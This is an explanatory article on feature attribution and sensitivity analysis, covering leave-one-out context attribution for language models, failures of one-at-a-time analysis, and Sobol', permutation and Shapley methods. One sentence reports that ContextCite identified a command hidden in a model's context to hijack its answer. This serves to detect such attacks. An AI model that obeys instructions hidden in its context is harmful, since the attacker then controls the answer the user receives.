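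Feng and colleagues found a more basic problem with deletion. They repeatedly removed the least important word from a text, recalculating the importance of the remaining words each time, for as long as the network's prediction stayed the same. They tested networks on answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions about images. The texts often shrank to one or two words. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the network still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

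People couldn't do the same, and their score on the passage questions fell from about 81 with the full question to 32 with the shortened one. When they chose between the shortened text and a version cut to the same length by removing words at random, they picked each about half the time on most of the tasks.

One question began as "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", about a passage that described the practice sites of two teams. "Broncos" had the lowest importance score of any word in the question. Removing it made it impossible to tell which team the question meant, but the network's answer and confidence hardly changed. According to Feng and colleagues, the score correctly showed that the network was not relying on a word it should have used. Deleting one word at a time from the full question would miss a failure of this kind if it appeared only after several words were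 removed.

They also found that the scores were unstable. In another question, removing one seemingly unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. A chart of single deletions that is accurate for the full sentence can therefore be wrong after one word is removed.

Feng and colleagues attribute this to neural networks being overconfident on inputs unlike their training data. A network trained only on complete questions has not been trained to be uncertain when most of a question is missing. They trained the networks further to be uncertain on the shortened texts. The average length at which reduction stopped then rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words on the passage questions, but only from 1.5 to 2.2 on the sentence pairs. Accuracy on normal inputs barely changed.

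### Leave-one-out attribution in language models

A language model returns text instead of a class, and the text can differ from run to run. Analysts therefore keep the model's original answer, remove part of the prompt, and calculate how probable that exact answer becomes.

The features are usually sentences, paragraphs or documents that accompany a question, such as search results. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, named the task context attribution. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score of a source sᵢ, for a query Q, a context C and a fixed response R, as:

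scoreᵢ = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ)

A score of 0.69 means the answer is half as probable without the source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a factor of two as their threshold for counting a source as relevant. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words and word fragments), so long answers can produce larger drops than short ones. An analyst can also score one sentence of the answer at a time, holding the preceding sentences fixed.

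The score identifies text that influenced the answer, whether or not it supports the answer. If a model gives a wrong answer because it misreads a sentence, that sentence should score highly even though it contradicts the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this contributive attribution, to distinguish it from the corroborative attribution that ordinary citations provide.

Leave-one-out takes one run per source plus one for the full prompt, so a context of 98 sentences needs 99 runs. ContextCite used 32 on an example of that length. Each run removes a random selection of sentences, about half on average, and a linear regression then estimates how much each sentence contributed. Thirty-two results can't normally determine 98 weights, so the regression favours solutions where most weights are zero. This fits the researchers' observation that usually only a few sentences matter to a given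 statement.

The ContextCite paper compared its method with leave-one-out and other methods on two question-answering datasets and one of news summaries, using two fairly small models. ContextCite with 32 runs matched or outperformed the alternatives. One test removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the answer's probability fell. Leave-one-out is the best possible method for choosing one sentence on this test, since it measures exactly that drop, but it may not choose the best set of three or five. When somebody had hidden a command in the context to hijack the answer, ContextCite ranked the command as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

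### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Liu and colleagues kept the leave-one-out definition and tried to approximate it at lower cost. Their main target was a version of Meta's Llama model with 70 billion parameters, on three datasets that ask questions about supplied documents. They combined several shortcuts:

- A language model processes text from left to right, so everything before the deleted source stays the same and the computer can reuse its stored calculations. This saves about half the computation in theory and made the process 1.6 times faster in practice.
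- The analyst can delete whole paragraphs first and examine the sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. With ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, keeping the top two paragraphs means 30 deletions instead of 100.
- A smaller model from the same family can score the large model's answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the scores of an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter one. For a model with 1 billion parameters the correlation was still 0.88.

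The combined shortcuts made attribution more than 300 times faster in some settings, and about 30 times faster than generating the answer. AttriBoT gave a better trade-off between accuracy and computing time than ContextCite, gradients or attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that control how much each token draws on the others. Accuracy here means agreement with the large model's exact leave-one-out scores, particularly on the few sources with unusually high scores. The comparison therefore measures how well each method reproduces leave-one-out, not whether leave-one-out is the right target.

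These shortcuts have no guaranteed accuracy. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove an accuracy guarantee for an algorithm that combines finite and infinitesimal changes. They give each token a variable that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully removed). The effect of raising one variable from 0 to 1 is a sum of terms for the slope, the curvature and so on. Back-propagation gives all the slopes exactly. The algorithm estimates the higher terms by calculating how the gradient changes in random directions, and it deletes, one by one, the tokens whose estimates are likely to have the largest errors.

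If the higher terms shrink fast enough, a condition Liaw and colleagues call stability, the number of model evaluations needed for an error of about ε is proportional to √(log(1/ε))/ε. This number doesn't depend on the length of the prompt, and halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles it. They also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor.

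However, the method needs access to the model's internals, and each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary run. The guarantee also depends on the stability condition. There is no agreed way to remove a token partially, and some ways break this condition. Liaw and colleagues gradually mask the token in the model's attention calculations. Their experiments on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters were consistent with stability, but that model is far smaller than those for which the saving would matter most.

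Many commercial models don't expose their internals, and some don't provide the probabilities that leave-one-out and ContextCite rely on. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) addresses hidden internals by treating the choice of which segments to test as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one.

### What a low score means

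*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) measures how much each sentence in a fixed answer depends on the supplied documents. It calculates the sentence's probability with the full context, with no context and with each passage removed in turn. If the probability hardly changes, the method flags the sentence as possibly unsupported by the documents. It also averages the drops in probability over several passages, because a claim may rest on more than one.

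Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that a passage can also get a low score because the model learned the same fact in training, so deleting the passage may have no effect. Their example is a documentation page stating that a command works in version 1 of a programming library. The page supports the model's answer, but it is redundant with the model's weights, so the model could have given the answer without it.

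Researchers compared a model's rankings of context segments before and after further training on documents containing the relevant information. They tested four methods, including AttriBoT and ContextCite. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical. Each context in their cybersecurity benchmark had six segments, and two random rankings of six segments would score roughly 0.3.

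Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the score is for. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider it correct to attribute an answer to no part of the context if the answer came from the model's training. Trinh and colleagues want a supporting passage to keep its score regardless of what the model learned earlier. The leave-one-out score measures only whether the text changed the answer's probability. A system that uses this score to choose citations may therefore discard the passage a reader needs to check the answer.

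## The case that features must be varied together

A one-at-a-time analysis never queries the model with two features changed at once. This isn't a problem if the model is additive, but if features interact, the results can leave out most of what the model does or count the same effect more than once.

### The loan score from both ends

For the applicant with no problems, changing all three features together raises the loan score, f = 2·x1 + x2 + 4·x2·x3, from 0 to 7. Changing them one at a time gives effects of 2, 1 and 0, which add up to only 3. The missing 4 points come from the interaction between debt and unstable income.

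The analyst could equally start from the applicant with all three problems and remove one at a time:

| Feature changed | Bar from (0,0,0) | Bar from (1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Recent missed payment | 2 | 2 |
| High debt | 1 | 5 |
| Unstable income | 0 | 4 |
| Sum of the bars | 3 | 11 |
| Change in score when all three change | 7 | 7 |

Now the sum is too large by 4. Lowering the debt removes the debt's own 1 point and the 4 points from the interaction. Stabilising the income removes the same 4 points. Each bar is right for a single change, but the applicant can lose those 4 points only once. A lender who added the two bars would expect the score to fall by 9 points if the applicant solved both problems, but it would fall by 5, from 7 to 2.

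The ranking of the features also changes. A missed payment has the longest bar in one chart and the shortest in the other, although the model is the same and the arithmetic is correct in both.

Averaging the two charts gives 2, 3 and 2, which add up to 7 and match the integrated gradients for this model. This works because the model's only interaction involves two features, so half of it goes to each. A term such as x1·x2·x3 would add nothing to the bars from (0,0,0) and its full size to all three bars from (1,1,1). Its averaged contributions would then add up to one and a half times its true effect.

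### AND, OR and exclusive-or

Even with only two yes-or-no features, every bar in a one-at-a-time chart can have zero length. The table gives the signed change in output for three simple functions, each from two baselines. Exclusive-or (XOR) returns 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1.

| Function | Baseline | Change first feature | Change second feature | Sum | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
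| AND | (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| AND | (1,1) | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| OR | (0,0) | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| OR | (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| XOR | (0,0) | +1 | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| XOR | (1,1) | +1 | +1 | +2 | 0 |

AND outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Starting from (0,0), changing either input alone leaves the output at 0, so both bars have zero length even though changing the two inputs together raises the output to 1.

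When a model computes the OR of two features and both are present, removing either one leaves the output unchanged because the other is enough to produce it. This redundancy can also affect leave-one-out attribution for language models. If two documents in a prompt both state the fact needed for the answer, deleting either leaves the other in place, so both may score close to zero.

At (1,1), redundant detectors pose the AND problem in reverse, since the alarm stops only if both switch off. A chart with empty bars for both features therefore fits at least three situations: the model ignores both features, it requires both to be on and neither is, or it requires only one and both are on.

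One-at-a-time analysis fails differently on XOR, which works like a staircase lamp with a switch at each end. Flipping either switch changes the light, and flipping both leaves it as it was. Changing either feature alone changes the output from every baseline, so the chart correctly shows that both features matter. But when the output starts at 0, adding the two bars gives a predicted rise of 2 for changing both features, even though the output can't exceed 1 and actually stays at 0.

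Partial dependence does worse on XOR. If the second switch is up in half the rows, the average output is 0.5 whether the first switch is up or down, so the curve is flat. A chart based on these curves would show both features as irrelevant. The curve is flat because the split is even. If the second switch were up in 90% of the rows, the average would fall from 0.9 to 0.1 as the first switch went from down to up. Individual curves would reveal the interaction in either case.

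Analysts sometimes use partial dependence to avoid the weaknesses of tornado diagrams. Bocconi University's *Making Risk Models More Understandable*, which summarizes a study of charts for risk models, reports that tornado diagrams can mislead when factors interact and presents partial dependence as one of the most promising alternatives.

### Leaving out one feature at a time

In machine learning, a group at the University of Ljubljana objected to the explanation methods of the time mainly because they handled redundant features poorly. Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja (2009), in *Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values*, proposed observing how a prediction changes across all possible subsets of features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, summarised the case against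 omitting one feature at a time, which they called "myopic".

They were partly criticising their own colleagues and themselves. They had in mind two general methods from 2008, one by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko and the other by Lemaire and co-authors. Both methods defined a feature's contribution as the model's prediction minus its average prediction over perturbed values of that feature. Averaging over many replacement values is better than choosing one, but the other features still stay fixed.

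Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate the problem with the Boolean expression "1 OR 1", which equals 1. Hiding the first value doesn't change the answer, so that value seems irrelevant. The second value seems irrelevant by the same reasoning, which leaves nothing to explain the answer.

To remedy this, they compare the output with its expected value when neither input is known. Three of the four possible inputs to OR give 1, so the expected output is 3/4, and learning both values raises it by 1/4. Learning either value alone also raises it by 1/4, and by symmetry each is credited with 1/8. In their 2010 paper they showed that dividing the credit this way gives the Shapley value, a solution from game theory.

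The drawback is the amount of computation, since the number of subsets doubles with every added feature. Štrumbelj and Kononenko dealt with this by sampling. Their later article, *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (2014), describes the method as based on sensitivity analysis, with all subsets of features perturbed.

The 2010 paper attributes the errors to "conditionally dependent" feature values, a phrase that can be mistaken for correlation in the data. The one-at-a-time method fails on OR even when the inputs are two independent coin flips. Their values are dependent only among cases with the same output. For example, if the result is 1 and the first coin is 0, the second must be 1. This dependence comes from the function, so removing correlation from the data wouldn't help.

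### The ball inside the cube

Examples with two or three features show that one-at-a-time analysis can fail, but they don't show how much of a large model it leaves untested. Saltelli and Annoni's *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) addresses that question with a geometric proof, which it presents as a "possibly definitive argument" against changing one factor at a time.

Suppose the analyst scales every feature to run from 0 to 1. With three features, the possible inputs fill a cube with sides of length 1. With more features they fill a higher-dimensional version of it, known as a hypercube. The baseline is at the centre, so changing one feature by up to 1/2 in either direction can reach the middle of a face but never a corner. All the tested points lie inside or on a ball of radius 1/2 that just touches the faces. For k features, the ball's share of the volume is:

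V(k) = π^(k/2) / (2^k · Γ(k/2 + 1))

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When k is even, Γ(k/2 + 1) is the factorial of k/2, so for ten features the formula gives π^5 / (1,024 × 120).

| Number of features | Share of the volume inside the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.0025 |
| 20 | 0.000000025 |

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, repeat the argument and conclude that with ten factors the method leaves over 99.75% of the space unexplored. They add that even this figure is too low, because the analysis tests only points along the axes and not the rest of the ball. With k features, the smallest region without dents that contains all the points fills 1/k! of the space, which is 1/6 for three features and less than one three-millionth for ten.

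The input combinations that one-at-a-time analysis leaves untested may include the cases that matter most. In *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (UABDivulga, 2016), Saltelli gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for a particular combination of inputs. An analyst who changes only one input at a time from the baseline will not find that combination.

But the volume left unexplored is a poor measure of how wrong a chart is. In an additive model, the effects of changing each feature separately add up exactly, so an analyst who sweeps each of ten features across its range can calculate the output everywhere, including the 99.75% of the hypercube outside the ball.

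The chart can also mislead when the ball fills most of the space. With two features, the ball covers 79% of the unit square. The model f = (x1 − ½)·(x2 − ½) returns exactly 0 at every point that differs from the centre in only one feature, so both bars have zero length. At the corners, however, the output is +¼ or −¼.

The percentage also isn't the share of inputs that an analyst has tested, because any finite set of points has zero volume, even a million points scattered at random through the hypercube. Random points are more useful than one-at-a-time points because nearly all of them differ from the baseline in several features at once, so they can expose an interaction. They also lie where most inputs are. In ten dimensions, a random point is typically about 0.9 from the centre, while no one-at-a-time point is more than 0.5 away.

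The geometric argument shows that an analyst who varies ten features one at a time must assume additivity over almost all of the input space. The resulting error depends on how large the interactions are. Some of the untested corners may also describe inputs that never occur, and ignoring those does little harm.

Saltelli and colleagues call the method perfunctory "unless the model is proven to be linear". This condition is stricter than the geometry requires, because a curved model can still be additive. It makes sense for the measures they have in mind, which reduce each feature to a slope or a difference between two points. A full sweep of each feature also captures curves, and fails only when features interact.

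### How common the practice is

Saltelli and colleagues also wanted to know how often published research depends on such analyses. They searched the Scopus database for journal articles from 2012 to 2017 that mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty in the title, abstract or keywords, and found about 6,000. They selected the twenty most cited in each of 19 subject areas, reasoning that other researchers copy the methods of influential papers. They read 324 papers, discarded 44 that contained no relevant analysis or varied only one factor, and kept 280.

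They report that 42% of the papers failed to explore the space of inputs properly. In their main table, 34% changed one factor at a time, 41% used a global method and 25% had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. The 42% seems to leave out that last group, since their tallies by subject list 215 one-at-a-time analyses and 297 global ones, and 215 out of 512 is 42%. (The tallies exceed 280 because a paper on two subjects appears under both.) Their conclusion gives a much wider range, from "over 20%" if every model of unclear form was linear to "up to 65%".

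"Global" here covers any analysis that moves factors together, including a scatterplot of results from random runs. It also covers methods that change one factor at a time from many baselines. The reviewers object to using only one baseline, and they count gradients as one-at-a-time analysis, however efficiently the computer calculates them.

More than 70% of the papers in immunology and microbiology used global methods, compared with about 10% in pharmacology and toxicology. In medicine, researchers often ran a model on thousands of random combinations of inputs to estimate the uncertainty in a result, then changed one input at a time to draw a tornado diagram explaining that uncertainty. They could have ranked the inputs without further runs by plotting the random results against each input. Saltelli and colleagues speculate that the researchers were unaware of this option or did not find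 it useful.

Some papers estimated the uncertainty itself by changing one input at a time and taking the lowest and highest outputs as the full range. Starting from the clean loan applicant, this method gives a range of 0 to 2 for a score that can reach 7.

The review is good evidence of which methods researchers use, but weaker evidence for the claim in its title that their results are "false". The reviewers did not rerun the models to see whether varying the inputs together would have changed a ranking. They classified 7% of the models as clearly linear and 61% as clearly nonlinear, and couldn't classify the other 32%. They did not record whether the nonlinear models were additive. The sample consists mainly of scientific and economic models, with computer science as one of the 19 areas, so it provides little evidence of how people explain trained models.

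Saltelli had given a much higher figure in 2016, when he wrote in UABDivulga, a research news site of the Autonomous University of Barcelona, that 96 out of 100 sensitivity analyses had this flaw. He cited his study with Ferretti and Tarantola, which searched the text of articles for the names of known global techniques instead of reading the articles. Saltelli and colleagues later explained that such a search exaggerates the problem because it counts papers that use "sensitivity analysis" to mean something else and misses simple global methods that have no special name. The later review's figure may also be lower because the highly cited papers it examined were better than average.

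Saltelli and colleagues suggest that one-at-a-time analysis persists because modelers are poorly trained in statistics and like knowing that any change in the output came from a single input. Another reason is that moving many inputs together makes a model more likely to crash, though they regard this as an advantage because the crashes expose bugs. A final reason, which they take from the economist Edward Leamer, is that varying everything may reveal an inconveniently wide range of results.

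### Running the analysis in both directions

An analyst limited to changing one feature at a time can still detect many interactions by using two baselines. Borgonovo and Rabitti (2023), in *Screening*, describe a "mirroring effect" that connects a tornado diagram with the same analysis run backwards. The effect of changing a feature alone in one direction has the same magnitude as its total effect, including all its interactions, in the other direction.

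Suppose x⁰ is the starting input and x¹ is the input with every feature changed. For feature i:

single effect = f(only i changed) − f(x⁰)

total effect = f(x¹) − f(everything changed except i)

interaction = total effect − single effect

The loan example shows why this works. The joint change of 7 consists of 2 points from the missed payment alone, 1 from debt alone, none from income alone and 4 from debt and income together. Changing everything except income produces only the pieces that don't involve income, which are 2 + 1 = 3. Subtracting this from 7 leaves all the pieces that do involve income, which here means the 4 points of the interaction. But comparing f(1,1,1) with f(1,1,0) is also what the analyst does when starting from (1,1,1) and changing income alone. The backward chart therefore contains the total effects, and the calculation is:

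(2, 5, 4) − (2, 1, 0) = (0, 4, 4)

Debt and income have an interaction worth 4 points, and the missed payment interacts with neither. The same 4 points appear in the entries for both debt and income, so adding the entries would count the interaction twice, as the backward bars did.

The procedure takes 2n + 2 queries for n features. For three yes-or-no features, that is 8 queries, which cover every possible combination. For ten, it is 22 queries, which cover 22 of the 1,024 possible combinations.

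*A Methodology for Determining Interactions in Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models* (2009) had already used this result on a reactor-safety model with 45 inputs. The model estimates how often a large loss of coolant at the Advanced Test Reactor would damage the core. Its inputs are the frequency of the initial accident and the probabilities of 44 other events, such as a pump failing to start. The analysis moved each input between the 5th and 95th percentiles of its uncertainty distribution, in both directions. This took 92 runs, whereas testing every combination of low and high values would have taken about 35 trillion.

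Core damage in this model requires several failures at once, so the formula multiplies their probabilities. When the probabilities all start low, raising one barely matters because the others it multiplies are still tiny. In the paper's results, the 45 single effects add up to only about 0.5% of the change when all the inputs vary together. The failure of heating and ventilation for one pump ranked 26th of the 45 inputs by its single effect but 3rd by its total effect, which was about a million times larger. The frequency of the initial accident came first in both rankings, but overall the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.03.

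A safety engineer who relied on the forward chart would therefore have prioritized the wrong equipment if several components might deteriorate together. The chart would still be correct for a plant where one component deteriorates while all the other components stay in their best condition.

The interaction scores don't show which features interact with each other. In the loan example, only debt and income have non-zero scores, so they must interact with each other. But if four features each scored 4, the model might contain two separate pairs, and the scores would not show which features belong to which pair.

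Interactions can also cancel. According to the 2009 paper, a score of zero doesn't prove that a feature has no interactions if the model isn't monotonic, meaning that raising a feature can increase the output in some cases and reduce it in others. A score of zero can mislead even in a monotonic model. For example, a majority vote returns 1 if at least two of three features are 1, so raising a feature never lowers the output. Changing one feature leaves the output at 0 when starting from (0,0,0) and at 1 when starting from (1,1,1), because the other two features still form a majority. Every bar in both charts is therefore empty and every interaction score is zero, although changing all three features moves the output from 0 to 1.

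The analyst would at least notice that bars adding up to 0 can't account for a change of 1. With four features, there may be no such discrepancy to notice. If a model returns 1 only when exactly two of the four features are 1, all ten queries return 0, because none of them changes exactly two features. For models that aren't monotonic, the 2009 paper suggests applying the method between more pairs of points, possibly chosen at random.

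## Methods that vary features together

The last section ended with a model that returns 1 only when exactly two of its four features are 1. One-at-a-time analysis from two baselines found no effect for any feature. Starting from (1,1,0,0) would have revealed the effects, because changing any one feature moves the output from 1 to 0. An analyst rarely knows in advance which starting points will reveal such effects, but can choose them at random.

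### Many starting points

The statistician Max Morris's 1991 paper *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* proposes experiments made up of individually randomized one-factor-at-a-time designs, for computer models with a moderate to large number of inputs. The analyst queries the model at a random point, then changes one feature at a time, querying after each change and leaving the changed features at their new values. This path of queries ends when every feature has changed once, and the next path begins at a new random point.

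Each path gives one effect per feature, which is the change in output divided by the change in the feature. Because the features keep their new values, the effects come from varied backgrounds. Two paths through the loan model, f = 2·x1 + x2 + 4·x2·x3, might look like this:

| Applicants visited (x1, x2, x3) | Scores | Effect of missed payment | Effect of high debt | Effect of unstable income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
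| 010 → 011 → 111 → 101 | 1, 5, 7, 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 101 → 100 → 110 → 010 | 2, 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The analyst summarizes each feature by the mean and standard deviation of its effects. A missed payment has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0. High debt has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and unstable income has 2 for both. These happen to match the exact values over all eight applicants, but two random paths would usually give somewhat different values.

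If a feature's effects show no spread, the feature had the same effect wherever the analyst tried it. A large spread can come from an interaction or, as with Qian and Mahdi's squared input, from a curved response. The response to a yes-or-no feature can't curve, so the spread in the loan model must come from an interaction.

Effects with opposite signs can cancel when averaged. In the four-feature model, turning a feature on raises the output in three-eighths of cases and lowers it in another three-eighths, so the mean effect is 0. The spread of the effects, 0.87, still shows that the feature matters. In 2007 Francesca Campolongo and colleagues proposed averaging the absolute effects instead, which gives 0.75 here.

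With r paths and n features, the method takes r·(n + 1) queries. Analysts typically use four to ten paths, so ten features need 44 to 110 queries. The results are too rough to measure exactly how much more one feature matters than another. Analysts usually apply the method to screen out features that hardly matter before running an analysis that needs more queries.

### Sobol' indices

The indices named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol' do give exact proportions. They treat the features as random and divide the variance of the output among them. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, which describes a software package for the purpose, define two shares for each feature:

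first-order share: Sᵢ = Var(E[f | xᵢ]) / Var(f)

total share: Tᵢ = E[Var(f | all features except xᵢ)] / Var(f)

To find a feature's first-order share, the analyst averages the output at each value of the feature and takes the variance of those averages. To find its total share, the analyst holds all the other features fixed, measures the variance of the output as this feature changes, and averages that variance over the settings of the other features.

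Suppose the three loan features are independent fair coin flips. The eight scores then have a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 5.25. A missed payment raises the average score by 2, as its partial dependence showed. A fair coin that moves a value by d contributes a variance of d²/4, so this difference contributes 1. The same calculation for the other features leaves part of the 5.25 unexplained:

| Source of variance | Difference in average score | Variance | Share of the total |
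|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 2 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| High debt | 3 | 2.25 | 0.43 |
| Unstable income | 2 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Interaction of debt and income | | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| All | | 5.25 | 1.00 |

Unstable income (x3) has a first-order share even though it appears only in a product, because half the applicants have high debt and so an unstable income adds 2 points on average. Subtracting the features' average effects leaves the interaction with a variance of 1.

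The total shares are 0.19 for a missed payment, 0.62 for debt and 0.38 for income. They add up to 1.19 because they count the interaction twice, once for each feature involved. The first-order shares leave out the interaction and add up to 0.81. First-order shares add up to 1 only if the model is additive, which Puy and colleagues consider rare in real models. A feature whose total share exceeds its first-order share must interact with at least one other feature.

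The shares depend on what the analyst assumes about the inputs, as do the bars of a one-at-a-time chart. If only 10% of applicants had high debt, the total share of unstable income would fall from 0.38 to 0.18, because fewer applicants would have the debt that makes unstable income matter. Puy and colleagues also warn that variance may describe uncertainty poorly when the output's distribution is very lopsided or has several peaks.

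The indices describe a model over a whole population, and *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) considers them unsuited to explaining the output for one particular input. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) nevertheless uses them to explain a model's decisions, and favours total shares because many attribution methods estimate only a feature's own contribution. The two are compatible if the "population" consists of altered versions of one input. The variance decomposition also needs independent features. *Variable importance without impossible data* notes that some ways of defining it for dependent features produce negative "variances".

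A full decomposition for ten features has 1,023 terms, 45 of them for pairs, so analysts usually estimate only the first-order and total shares. They draw two random tables, A and B, with N rows each. For each feature, they copy A and replace that feature's column with the one from B. They then run the model on all the tables. This takes N·(n + 2) queries for n features, or 12,000 for ten features and 1,000 rows.

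### What single changes pick up

Each row of table A differs from its counterpart in the altered copy in just one feature. The total share, which includes every interaction, therefore comes entirely from one-at-a-time changes. For independent features, the relationship is:

E[(f(X) − f(X with xᵢ redrawn))²] = 2 · Var(f) · Tᵢ

This is because, when all the features except xᵢ are fixed, the outputs before and after redrawing xᵢ are independent draws from the same distribution. If that distribution has variance s², their difference has mean zero and variance 2s², so the expected squared difference is also 2s². Averaging s² over all settings of the other features gives Var(f)·Tᵢ, by the definition of the total share.

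The formula holds for the loan model. Redrawing x3 changes its value half the time, and the change affects only the half of applicants with high debt, whose scores move by 4 points. The mean squared change is therefore 16 × ¼ = 4.0, and the formula gives 2 × 5.25 × 0.38, which is also 4.0. The mean squared change is 2.0 for a missed payment and 6.5 for debt.

The common criticism that one-at-a-time changes cannot detect interactions holds for changes from a single baseline, which is the practice Saltelli and colleagues object to. But the squared changes, averaged over enough starting points, include the full effect of every interaction.

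However, they do not identify the other feature. An analyst can't tell from the three averages alone that an interaction exists, because the additive model 2·x1 + √13·x2 + √8·x3 produces the same values of 2.0, 6.5 and 4.0. The analyst can distinguish the models by also measuring the variance of the output, which equals half the sum of the averages in an additive model. Here half the sum is 6.25, but the loan score has a variance of only 5.25, so some of the variance must have been counted twice.

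Permutation importance has the same strength and weakness. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, prove that permutation importance equals the mean squared change in the formula above if the error measure is squared error, the model predicts perfectly and the replacement values are independent of the other features. Shuffling unstable income would therefore raise the loan model's mean squared error from 0 to about 4, entirely because of the interaction with debt.

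Random noise in the outcomes doesn't affect this result, because it adds the same amount to the error before and after shuffling, but systematic errors in the model do affect it. For example, Molnar and colleagues trained a model on pure noise, and its predictions changed with features that had no permutation importance.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) lists several equivalent forms of the total index and calls the distinction between variance-based and error-based approaches artificial. One form is the loss of explained variance when a feature is unavailable. The best possible prediction of the loan score without income would explain 62% of its variance, 38 percentage points less than the best possible prediction with income.

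Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, are more critical of permutation tests. They class them among the methods that remove at most one feature, and argue that such methods don't account for interactions. This objection is compatible with the formula. Permutation importance includes interactions, but it counts each one in full for every feature involved, so the scores don't add up to the model's total performance.

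### Shapley values

Shapley values do divide up a total. The analyst starts from the baseline, changes the features one after another, credits each with the resulting change in output, and averages the credits over all the possible orders. An equivalent formula uses sets of features:

φᵢ = (1/n) · Σ [f(S and i) − f(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i. Here f(S) is the output when the features in S have their new values and the rest have their baseline values. C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of size |S| that leave out feature i.

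When the three problems are added one at a time to an applicant who has none, a missed payment adds 2 points whatever the order. Debt adds 1 point if it comes before unstable income and 5 if it comes after. Each case occurs in half the orders, so debt adds 3 points on average. Unstable income adds 0 points before debt and 4 after, for an average of 2. The averages of 2, 3 and 2 add up to the full change of 7 points.

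*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) lists four axioms, and only this division satisfies all of them. The values add up to the total change, interchangeable features get equal values, a feature that never changes the output gets zero, and the values for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate values. For a product of three features, each feature gets a third of the total change, whereas averaging the forward and backward charts gave values that added up to one and a half times the true effect.

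Every term in the formula is still a one-at-a-time change, and a single order is a Morris path from the baseline to the input. The number of backgrounds doubles with every added feature, so the full calculation takes a lot of computation and analysts usually sample the orders. Covert and colleagues prove that the variance of their sampled estimates is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples.

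The popular software method SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, usually replaces missing features with values from a dataset instead of one fixed baseline. For the coin-flip applicants, the calculation then starts from the average score of 2.5. The applicant with all three problems gets values of 1 for the missed payment, 2 for debt and 1.5 for income, which account for the 4.5 points above average. (How to choose the replacement values when features are correlated is a separate dispute.)

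Covert and colleagues apply the same division to a model's predictive performance over a whole dataset, in a method called SAGE. If the loan model predicts perfectly and the analyst uses squared error, SAGE splits the interaction's variance equally between debt and income:

| Share of variance | Missed payment | High debt | Unstable income | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
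| SAGE | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Total | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.19 |

Shapley values add up correctly because they split the interaction among the features, but this also hides the interaction. The additive model 2·x1 + 3·x2 + 2·x3 has the same Shapley values as the loan model, yet it gives an applicant whose only problem is unstable income a score of 2, while the loan model gives 0. Covert and colleagues describe Shapley values as the best additive approximation of the outputs for all sets of features, under a particular weighting of the sets, and an additive approximation has no term for interactions.

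### Finding the pair

To find out which features interact, the analyst has to change at least two of them and compare the joint effect with the separate ones. Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic, from *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, does this with partial dependence. For features j and k:

H²ⱼₖ = Σ [PDⱼₖ − PDⱼ − PDₖ]² / Σ PD²ⱼₖ

PDⱼₖ is the average output with features j and k both set to chosen values, PDⱼ and PDₖ are the averages with only j or only k set, and the sums run over the rows of the data. The analyst first subtracts the mean from each function. The result is the fraction of the pair's joint variation that the separate curves don't explain.

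In the loan example, debt and income together account for a variance of 4.25, of which their interaction contributes 1. H² for this pair is therefore 1/4.25, or about 0.24. H² is 0 for both pairs that include the missed payment, so it correctly identifies debt and income as the interacting pair. It also detects the interaction in exclusive-or, where both features seemed irrelevant because their partial dependence curves were flat. Those curves account for none of the variance, so H² is 1.

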